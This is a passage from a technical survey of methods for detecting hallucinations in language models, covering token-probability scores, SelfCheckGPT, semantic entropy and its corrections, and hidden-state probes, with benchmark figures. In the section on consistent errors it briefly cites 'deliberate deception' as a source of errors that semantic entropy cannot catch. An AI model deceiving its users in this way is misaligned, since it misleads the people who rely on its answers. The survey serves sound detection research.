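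Whether stated confidence or token probabilities work better varies. On the table questions, Google's Gemini reached an AUROC of 0.812 with stated confidence and 0.507 with P(True). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead found that stated confidence was uninformative, while entropy computed from the token probabilities in a single pass separated right from wrong answers substantially better.

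### The pattern of uncertainty across an answer

Perplexity summarizes an answer's token probabilities as a single average. Two papers from 2026 examine whether the individual probabilities contain more information, which would help detect errors surrounded by easily predicted tokens.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tests whether token entropies are distributed differently in hallucinations and correct answers. The study covered 80 pairings of a model with a set of questions, with 500 answers per pairing, and pooled the token entropies separately for hallucinations and correct answers. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 pairings, and in all 80 once the difference in means was subtracted, so they differ in shape as well as in average. The difference is small, however. The widest gap between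 the two cumulative distributions had a median of 10 percentage points across pairings, and with so many pooled tokens even a slight difference is statistically significant.

Their detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), combines the average entropy $\bar h$ of an answer with its highest entropy $h_{\max}$:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h) \cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

$F_0(x)$ is the share of tokens in known correct answers whose entropy is at most $x$. If the average entropy is higher than that of 70% of those tokens and the maximum is higher than that of 98%, the score is 0.83. Building $F_0$ from unlabelled answers worked about equally well.

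The gain over perplexity is modest. For Llama 3 8B, AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.627 on one set of reading questions and fell from 0.727 to 0.719 on a set of trivia. Villani and colleagues also used the same 500 answers to build $F_0$ and to measure AUROC. They prove that the test's error rates approach zero as answers get longer, but they assume that token entropies are independent draws and that their distribution differs between correct and hallucinated answers. They acknowledge that no such test works if a model's entropies are the same when it hallucinates as when it is right, and that the score weakens for answers shorter than about ten tokens, which would include "Canberra" and "Sydney".

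*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) also uses the order of the tokens. Its detector receives the 20 highest log-probabilities at each position plus five derived values, such as the entropy among the tokens the model did not choose. A small recurrent neural network reads this sequence forwards and backwards, keeps the 15% of positions with the strongest response and outputs a probability of hallucination. Unlike perplexity, the detector needs training, for which the researchers used about 60,000 labelled responses.

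HALT's evaluation relies mainly on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over hallucinated and correct answers. HALT scored 0.67, while the best classifier that saw only summary statistics of each answer scored 0.43. Answer length does not explain the result, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. But macro-F1 depends on a threshold, and using one threshold for all tasks puts simple scores such as perplexity at a disadvantage. On RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on source documents, perplexity trailed HALT by 40 points of macro-F1 but only 8 points of AUROC, even though HALT's training data included RAGTruth examples.

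Shapiro and colleagues ran responses from many sources through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability it assigned to each, so most of these tests did not measure a model's uncertainty about its own answer. On answers that Llama had written, AUROC was 0.90 for questions about short passages, 0.65 for conversational questions and 0.59 for summaries.

HALT does not transfer well between models. The detector trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 0.67 to 0.54 on Qwen's, close to the 0.51 of weighted random guessing. Each model needs its own detector, so a difference in average score between two models could be due to the detectors as much as the answers.

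### What commercial interfaces return

Sequence probability and perplexity need only the probability of each generated token from the provider. Entropy, CCP and HALT also need the probabilities of alternative tokens, and P(True) needs the probability of "True" even when "False" is more likely.

Detectors often need only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. Shapiro and colleagues found that in twelve models the 20 most likely tokens held at least 95% of the probability, the top five held at least 88%, and the top one held 57% to 65%. Limiting the HALT detector to one value per position lowered its macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.59.

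OpenAI's interface limits the token probabilities that some customers can get. When Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4, it returned only one. According to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, log-probabilities have been unavailable for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, since the release of o1-preview. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* switched reasoning off and received log-probabilities for ordinary text, but an empty list for answers in a fixed data format. The user wanted a confidence score for classification labels, which are often returned in fixed formats.

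### How post-training changes the probabilities

After pretraining, in which they learn to predict ordinary text, models tend to have well-calibrated token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews the evidence that post-training significantly degrades this calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found this in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. They explain that this training pushes probability towards whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests.

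*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why a language model can be calibrated about the meaning of its answers as well as about its tokens. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the actual next token, and under certain conditions minimising this penalty produces both kinds of calibration. The same holds for supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same penalty to example responses. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though it does not rule it out.

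*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Mistral and Llama models through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The entropy of the first token fell from stage to stage, and the number of confident errors grew by as much as 13.7 times.

Post-training can worsen calibration without worsening detection. If it only sharpened the probabilities, as a lower temperature does, P(True) would keep its AUROC, because sharpening a choice between two options never changes how the answers are ranked. Sharpening alone would, however, produce more confident errors if the cutoff for "confident" stayed fixed. The success of the temperature correction suggests sharpening caused much of the miscalibration in 2022, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no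 temperature can undo. Even sharpening alone would distort comparisons between models, as a lower temperature does.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* requires a model to have an estimate of how likely each answer is before it writes the first token, and a model that works out its answer along the way may not have one. The probability of the final answer also depends on the reasoning before it. Once a model has written several sentences concluding that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the token "Sydney" can have a probability close to 1, even if another run would have concluded that the capital is Canberra.

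## Disagreement between repeated answers

A detector can run the model again to see whether it reaches a different answer. Comparing the meanings of several answers largely prevents differences in wording from affecting the result, and it needs only black-box access. It takes more computation than reading token probabilities, because the model has to answer several times and another program has to compare the answers.

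### Checking each sentence against fresh samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, designed a check of this kind for long passages. The model writes a main response at temperature 0 and then $N$ samples for the same prompt at temperature 1. The method compares each sentence $r$ of the main response with every sample $S_n$ and averages the disagreement $d$, which runs from 0 (the sample supports the sentence) to 1:

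$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d(r, S_n)$$

To test it, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and drew 20 samples for each. Annotators judged 40% of the 1,908 sentences in the articles entirely hallucinated, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. Since 73% of the sentences contained an error, random scores would have an area under the precision-recall curve of about 73%.

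The five variants measure disagreement differently. For each variant, the table gives the area under the curve for finding sentences with errors and the correlation between its average score for a passage and the human rating.

| Variant | How it compares a sentence with the samples | Area | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Measures its similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0% | 0.58 |
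| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about it and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers | 84.3% | 0.61 |
| Word counts | Looks for its rarest word across all the samples | 85.6% | 0.65 |
| Natural language inference | Estimates the probability that each sample contradicts it | 92.5% | 0.74 |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports it | 93.4% | 0.78 |

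The best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities, which uses only the least likely token in the sentence, had an area of 87.5% and a correlation of 0.58. Only the inference and prompt variants clearly beat it at finding errors. They also did better on a harder test, which counted only entirely hallucinated sentences as errors and left out passages that were hallucinated throughout. On that test, the prompt variant had an area of 53% and the inference variant 45%, compared with 39% for the best token-probability score and 30% for random scores.

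Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. For the prompt variant, this barely changed the area under the curve for finding errors (93.6%), but it raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.86 and the area on the harder test from 53% to 65%. The samples therefore substituted well for a reference in separating accurate from inaccurate sentences, but less well in identifying the worst sentences. This evidence comes from one model, which made errors in nearly three quarters of its sentences.

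With 20 samples and an average of eight sentences per passage, the prompt variant takes 160 calls to a language model for each passage. Using only four samples lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.76. The prompt's wording can also cause false alarms, since a sample that omits a true detail doesn't support it. The inference variant handles omissions differently, by ignoring the "neutral" verdict and weighing only entailment against contradiction.

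The word-count variant counts synonyms as different words, so an unusual synonym looks like a possible hallucination. A module in a later system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, adds together the frequencies of words with very similar meanings.

### Checking and voting

Self-consistency decoding instead uses repeated samples to choose an answer, returning the one that most samples agree on. Manakul and colleagues cite evidence that this helps models that reason step by step. Suppose the model in case C has told a user that the capital is Sydney. Self-consistency decoding would replace this answer with Canberra, the majority choice. SelfCheckGPT would keep the answer and score it at about 0.7, because seven of the ten samples contradict it. It would score "Canberra" at about 0.4.

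SelfCheckGPT can therefore give the wrong answer a higher score than the right one in case C, because the majority there is right. A score based only on the spread of the samples cannot do this. In case B, however, voting returns Sydney, and SelfCheckGPT gives Sydney a score of 0.

### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The method samples several answers, clusters them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the distribution over the clusters. SelfCheckGPT's score instead measures how well the samples support one particular answer.

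One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The clustering treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. The test attaches the question to both answers, because "Paris" makes a claim only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The program takes the samples in order and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. If none matches, the sample starts a new cluster. Ten samples need nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if all their meanings differ. Each comparison takes two entailment judgements, one in each direction.

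Requiring entailment in both directions separates vague answers from specific ones. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, one sampled answer gave the launch date of a television service as 1998, and two others gave it as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers in two clusters and flagged a correct answer.

If $P(c)$ is the probability of cluster $c$, then

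$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c)$$

The count-based or "discrete" version estimates $P(c)$ as the share of samples in the cluster, which requires only the text. In case C,

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. In cases A and B there is one cluster with probability 1, and $\ln 1 = 0$, so both score 0. The score for case A stays at 0 even if the model phrases "Canberra" in many ways.

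The likelihood-weighted version uses the probabilities $p(a_s)$ that the model assigned to the sampled texts:

$$P(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} p(a_s)}{\sum_{s} p(a_s)}$$

Farquhar and colleagues first normalise these probabilities for length. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that sums over all samples, so a common answer counts twice, once for appearing often and once for being probable. With this formula and one-token answers, the clusters in case C get weights of 3.6, 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.59. In practice, however, McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions gave nearly identical cluster distributions on average.

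The 2023 paper used yet another formula, which averaged $-\log P(c)$ over the clusters. This would give 1.34 in case C because Melbourne, sampled once, counts as much as Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues later switched to the weighted form because it gave much better results.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the original paper for introducing semantic entropy without a proper theoretical basis, and derives it as a measure of *aleatoric* uncertainty. This is uncertainty in the distribution of outputs, as opposed to *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing information. The distinction matters for ambiguous questions, such as Pawar and colleagues' example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model with this information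 could still have high semantic entropy.

### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of models with up to 30 billion parameters and no training as assistants. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory, and CoQA, which asks about a supplied paragraph. For the largest model, with ten samples per question, the AUROCs were:

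| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, the ten sampled answers had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy beat length-normalised entropy by only one to three percentage points, while P(True) did much worse. However, the researchers later found bugs in their code that had made their 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

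The study by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* covered six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The answers were full sentences, and GPT-4 marked them right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

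| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on correctness labels | 0.687 |

The count-based version performed about as well as the likelihood-weighted one. Semantic entropy was stable across the model families and sizes, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81. Its lead over ordinary entropy was larger than in 2023, perhaps because full sentences can be worded in more ways.

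These AUROCs count every wrong answer as an error, including those the model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be one of the main kinds of error, because semantic entropy beat a probe that can detect other kinds as well. This inference is weak, since the probe was a simple classifier trained on only 400 questions per dataset and may have lost because it was poor at detecting errors. The researchers also withheld the source passages that accompany some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations, so they may make up a smaller share of errors in ordinary use.

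The method is not designed to detect consistent errors. In the University of Oxford's press release about the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Sebastian Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The group's blog post lists sources of such mistakes, including false facts or bad reasoning learned in training, training that does not carry over to a new setting, and deliberate deception.

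### Semantic entropy for long biographies

A paragraph contains many claims, so two paragraphs rarely have the same meaning. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not solve this, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the original was about their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore convert each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
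2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The method computes count-based semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

Including the original claim makes the score depend on the biography's text. If the three new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, the entropy is 0.56 instead of 0. If more than half of the answers to a question are refusals, the method sets the entropy to its maximum.

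The test of semantic entropy used GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. Of the 150 claims in these biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and a direct question to the model about whether the claim was likely to be true. However, when the system rejected at least the most uncertain 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). Most of semantic entropy's errors came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation because it needs 18 new answers per claim.

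### Settings that change the score

**Number of samples.** On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond ten samples, and the group recommends about five in a later blog post. Pawar and colleagues compared 3 to 20 samples on newer models. Ten gave the highest average AUROC, though the best number varied between datasets. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, even with about five samples. Some researchers avoid this extra computation by training probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states.

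**Temperature.** A low temperature hides alternative answers, and a high one produces nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues obtained the best AUROC at 0.5 on both datasets. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were meaningless strings of words from the paragraph, and the accuracy of the equivalence test fell from over 92% to 61%. The best temperature also depends on the task. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both token probabilities and disagreement between samples. Its AUROC on ambiguous questions fell from 0.70 at temperature 0.5 to 0.46 at 1.2, but on questions that combine facts from several articles it rose from 0.63 to 0.71.

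**Entailment model.** Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between full sentences. For the short answers about biographies, they used DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained for the task, and required entailment in only one direction, provided neither answer contradicted the other. Wrongly splitting equivalent answers raises the entropy, as with the launch date, and wrongly merging different ones lowers it. In one of their examples, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

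**Similarity threshold.** Pawar and colleagues cluster answers by cosine similarity instead of entailment. They convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and put two answers in the same cluster if the similarity of their vectors reaches a threshold, which was between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the dataset. A threshold that is too low merges answers that differ only in a name or a digit, even if that difference decides whether the answer is true.

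### What ten identical samples can rule out

A semantic entropy of 0 from ten samples is only an estimate. If all other meanings together have probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent samples miss them is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.1$ and ten samples, this is 35%. Setting the chance to 5% gives the largest $q$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

| Samples, all with the same meaning | Other meanings could still have a total probability of |
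|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Ten identical samples therefore make it unlikely that the model is as divided as in case C, where the other answers have a total probability of 40%. They do not rule out a model that gives a different answer one time in five. If that answer always had the same meaning, the true entropy would be 0.50.

These limits apply to the temperature used for sampling. For a choice between two one-token answers, a limit of 26% at temperature 0.5 corresponds to 37% at temperature 1, because lowering the temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely.

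More samples narrow the uncertainty about what the model would say, but not about whether it is true.

### Correcting for missing clusters

Samples that miss some meanings make the entropy estimate too low on average. If the model in case C has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its true entropy is 0.90, but the count-based estimate from ten random samples averages 0.78. About a third of the time, none of the ten samples is Melbourne, the answer with probability 0.1.

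McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. Many species seen only once suggest that there are others nobody has seen. If $f_1$ of the $k$ clusters contain a single sample, the Good–Turing method estimates the coverage as $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$ and the total number of meanings as $k/\hat{C}$. In case C only Melbourne appears once, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3.3. An existing formula then adjusts the entropy:

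$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{c} \frac{\hat{C}P(c)\log\bigl(\hat{C}P(c)\bigr)}{1 - \bigl(1 - \hat{C}P(c)\bigr)^n}$$

This gives 1.06 in case C, which is too high because the ten samples happen to match the model's probabilities exactly. The Good–Turing estimate fails when every sample has a different meaning, so the researchers combine it with another estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail each other.

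The correction was tested on five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four datasets, with the likelihood-weighted entropy of 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, the corrected estimate had a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected one in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the correction reduced the error from 2.04 to 0.73.

Better entropy estimates also improved the detection of wrong answers, but the estimated number of meanings ranked above every version of semantic entropy on this task, including the likelihood-weighted one. The correction leaves the entropy at 0 in cases A and B because no cluster there contains just one sample, which makes the estimated coverage 1.

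### Using degrees of similarity

Clustering treats two answers as either equivalent or completely different. Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the degrees of similarity between them instead. The Von Neumann entropy tested by Pawar and colleagues does this with a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of samples. After scaling the matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, the score is

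$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If every similarity is either 0 or 1, each nonzero eigenvalue is the fraction of samples in one cluster, and the result is count-based semantic entropy. Case C again gives 0.90.

Suppose instead that a model reads the amount on a cheque as $1,250 six times and $1,260 four times, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.95. With a clustering threshold of 0.85, all ten samples fall into one cluster and the entropy is 0. With a threshold of 0.96, there are two clusters and the entropy is 0.67. Von Neumann entropy needs no threshold and gives 0.11, which is low but still higher than the 0 it gives when the model repeats an answer exactly.

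Von Neumann entropy can recover disagreement that clustering hides. For GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.77 on handwritten cheques with Von Neumann entropy and 0.50 with standard semantic entropy. On financial summaries, where the samples for nearly every hallucinated answer fell into a single cluster, the values were 0.75 and 0.49. The samples in those clusters cannot all have been identical, since both measures would then have given an entropy of 0. The benefit depends on the model. For GPT-4.1-mini, Von Neumann entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on the cheques and 0.47 on the summaries.

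McCabe and colleagues found that three methods in their comparison could plausibly rank first: kernel language entropy and two estimates of the number of meanings. They consider kernel language entropy harder to interpret than a count of meanings.

### Adding logits to the clusters

Measuring degrees of similarity does not help if the samples are identical. In 2025, Ma and colleagues introduced semantic energy, which adds the model's raw token scores, called logits, to the semantic clusters. Pawar and colleagues class the method as white-box because commercial interfaces do not return these scores.

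Converting logits to probabilities loses information. Two tokens with logits of 5 and 3 have the same probabilities as two with logits of 15 and 13, because probabilities depend only on the difference. A detector that uses logits could therefore score cases A and B differently even though semantic entropy is 0 in both. This would help only if logits tended to differ between right and wrong answers, which is not mathematically guaranteed.

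### Adjusting unstable sequence probabilities

The likelihood-weighted version takes the probability of each sampled text at face value. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, argue that some of these probabilities are unstable and should count for less. They represent the probabilities as a wave function in a quantum tensor network, a mathematical structure from physics that runs on an ordinary computer. They then calculate how much the representation would shift under a small disturbance. A large shift gives the probability $p$ a high uncertainty $U(p)$, and the method replaces $p$ with the value $\hat{p}$ that maximises

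$$-\log\bigl(\hat{p}^2 + (1-\hat{p})^2\bigr) - \frac{\lambda}{U(p)}\,\text{KL}(\hat{p}\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is largest at $\hat{p} = 0.5$. The second penalises moving away from the original probability $p$, where KL measures the distance and $\lambda$ is a constant. The penalty is weaker for unstable probabilities, so they move closer to 0.5. The method then adds up the adjusted probabilities in each cluster, rescales the totals to sum to 1 and computes the Rényi entropy, $-\log \sum_c P(c)^2$. Without any adjustment, the cluster shares in case C would give an entropy of 0.78.

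Vipulanandan and colleagues report consistent improvements in AUROC over earlier methods across 116 experiments, using four datasets and eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The gains are somewhat surprising, since the count-based version of semantic entropy ignores sequence probabilities and performs about as well as the weighted one. In case B, the adjustment cannot change the entropy because all ten samples belong to one cluster, whose probability is always 1 after rescaling.

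## Probes that read the model's hidden states

Repeated sampling cannot separate case A from case B, but the model's hidden states might still differ between right and wrong answers. Probes are small classifiers that read these states. They need very little extra computation because the model produces the states anyway.

### Layers, token positions and training

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for the token, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and outputs an updated list of the same length, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state.

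Each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a 96-token answer produces about 12.6 million numbers. Most probes use only a small part of this, such as one layer at one token position. The last token of the answer is a common choice because its hidden state can contain information about the whole answer. A probe that reads the last token of the question can make its prediction before the model writes anything.

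The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is wrong:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If a hidden state had only two numbers, (2, −1), weights of (0.5, 1.5) and a constant of 0.2 would give a total of −0.3 and a probability of 0.43. A non-linear probe adds one or more small layers before this step.

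Training usually takes five steps:

1. The model answers many questions.
2. People or a program label each answer right or wrong.
3. The researchers save the hidden state at the chosen layer and position.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that wrong answers get high probabilities and right answers get low ones.
5. The researchers test the probe on answers that they left out of training.

A supervised probe is reference-free only after training, because training requires labeled answers. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to label Llama 2's answers to questions about supplied passages. Once trained, the probes needed only the hidden states. A probe took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, while generating the answer took over 4 seconds.

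This procedure trains the probe to use any pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, whether or not that pattern reflects uncertainty. The pattern could instead reflect the type of question, the obscurity of the subject or something closer to the truth of the answer. A supervised probe could therefore detect the error in case B, which a measure of uncertainty cannot do, but it could also learn a shortcut that fails on other questions.

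### A classifier for true and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe called SAPLMA, a network with three small layers, to predict correctness directly. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most of the false statements combine a subject with another subject's property, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

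At the best of the five layers tested, the probes' average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with about 50% for guessing. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. OPT was right only 54% of the time when given a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true.

SAPLMA also avoids some problems with token probabilities. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but the probe gave the first statement a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance. Unusual words could still mislead the probe. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a 5% chance of being true, although the researchers counted it as true.

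The results were weaker on text that the model wrote itself. On 245 factual sentences generated by OPT, accuracy was between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, and AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76. The probe classified about 70% of these sentences as true, although only 49% were. Choosing a new cutoff using some of the sentences raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4 reached 84% on the full set from the text alone. The best layer changed from the 20th for the prewritten statements to the 28th for OPT's own sentences.

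### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) trains linear probes to predict uncertainty instead of correctness. The researchers save the hidden state from the model's greedy answer to each training question and compute count-based semantic entropy from ten more answers sampled at temperature 1. They then split the questions into low- and high-entropy groups, choosing the cutoff that keeps the entropies closest to their group's average. The probe learns to predict the group from the hidden state. Training requires the samples but no correct answers, and the trained probe needs only one answer per question.

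The disadvantage is that the probe learns to miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses. Cases A and B would both fall in the low-entropy group, so even a probe that predicted the groups perfectly would not detect the error in case B.

In tests on five models, the probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. Probes that read the last token of the question, before the model began to answer, did only slightly worse. Some of this success may come from detecting the type of question. One dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible.

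Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues added a helpful passage to trivia questions for Llama 2 7B. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. However, the probes were worse at finding wrong answers than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

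### Measuring spread without labels

EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced, needs no training or labels. The model writes $K = 10$ samples at temperature 0.5, and the method takes the hidden state of each sample's last token from a middle layer. It then computes the covariance between every pair of hidden states, which is high when they are similar. After adding $\alpha = 0.001$ to the diagonal of this covariance matrix, it averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

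$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

For two samples with variance 1 and covariance $\rho$, the eigenvalues are $1 + \rho + \alpha$ and $1 - \rho + \alpha$. EigenScore is −3.11 if the hidden states are identical, −0.83 if $\rho$ is 0.9, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Like von Neumann entropy, it uses degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into clusters.

For LLaMA-7B, Chen and colleagues obtained these AUROCs:

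| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |

EigenScore's lead was largest on CoQA and SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage. It had no advantage on TriviaQA, where most answers are only one or two words long.

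If all ten samples are the word "Sydney", their hidden states are identical and EigenScore measures no spread, even if the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence by limiting extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer during sampling. This raised the AUROC of three sampling-based scores by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The test included all kinds of errors, so it does not show whether the gain came from detecting wrong answers that the model repeats across samples.

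*D-Score* avoids sampling as well as training. *D-Score* (2026) computes a score from the hidden states of a single pass through the model.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) scores every token of a long answer to find made-up entities, such as names, dates and citations. Because entities have clear boundaries in the text, the system can flag one as soon as the model writes it, without waiting for a complete claim.

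To get labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check the entities in them. They counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information. A human annotator agreed with the label for 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test with errors deliberately added to Wikipedia text, the labelling procedure caught 81% of the 904 errors but flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The reported AUROCs therefore measure agreement with imperfect labels.

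A linear probe gives each token a probability of being hallucinated, and the highest probability within an entity becomes the entity's score. An error may lie in only part of an entity, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so training starts by fitting all tokens and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity. One high score is then enough to flag a hallucinated entity, but every token of a supported entity must score low.

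For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model's layers together with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. These additions can change what the model writes, so the training also penalised changes to its behaviour.

### Near-perfect results on prewritten answers

The highest AUROCs come from Aiersilan (2026), *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, which compared detectors on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, stored at reduced numerical precision. Linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on four datasets, while EigenScore and two measures of agreement between samples never exceeded 0.541. Non-linear probes scored at most 0.01 higher than linear ones, so a weighted sum of the hidden state was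 enough to separate the two classes.

All four datasets supply the answers or claims. The probes read the hidden state after the model has processed the supplied answer, but the sampling methods generate new answers from the question and ignore the supplied one. If a question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, both items get a sampling score from the same distribution. The expected AUROC is then 0.5, however well the method measures uncertainty. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and attributes the sampling methods' poor results to the test design.

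Prewritten answers can also make the probe's task easier. The model often would not have generated the wrong answers in a dataset, so the probe may only need to detect a mismatch with what the model would generate. There may be no such mismatch when the model makes its own mistake. SAPLMA's lower accuracy on sentences that OPT generated is consistent with this, although those sentences also differed from the training statements in style and subject.

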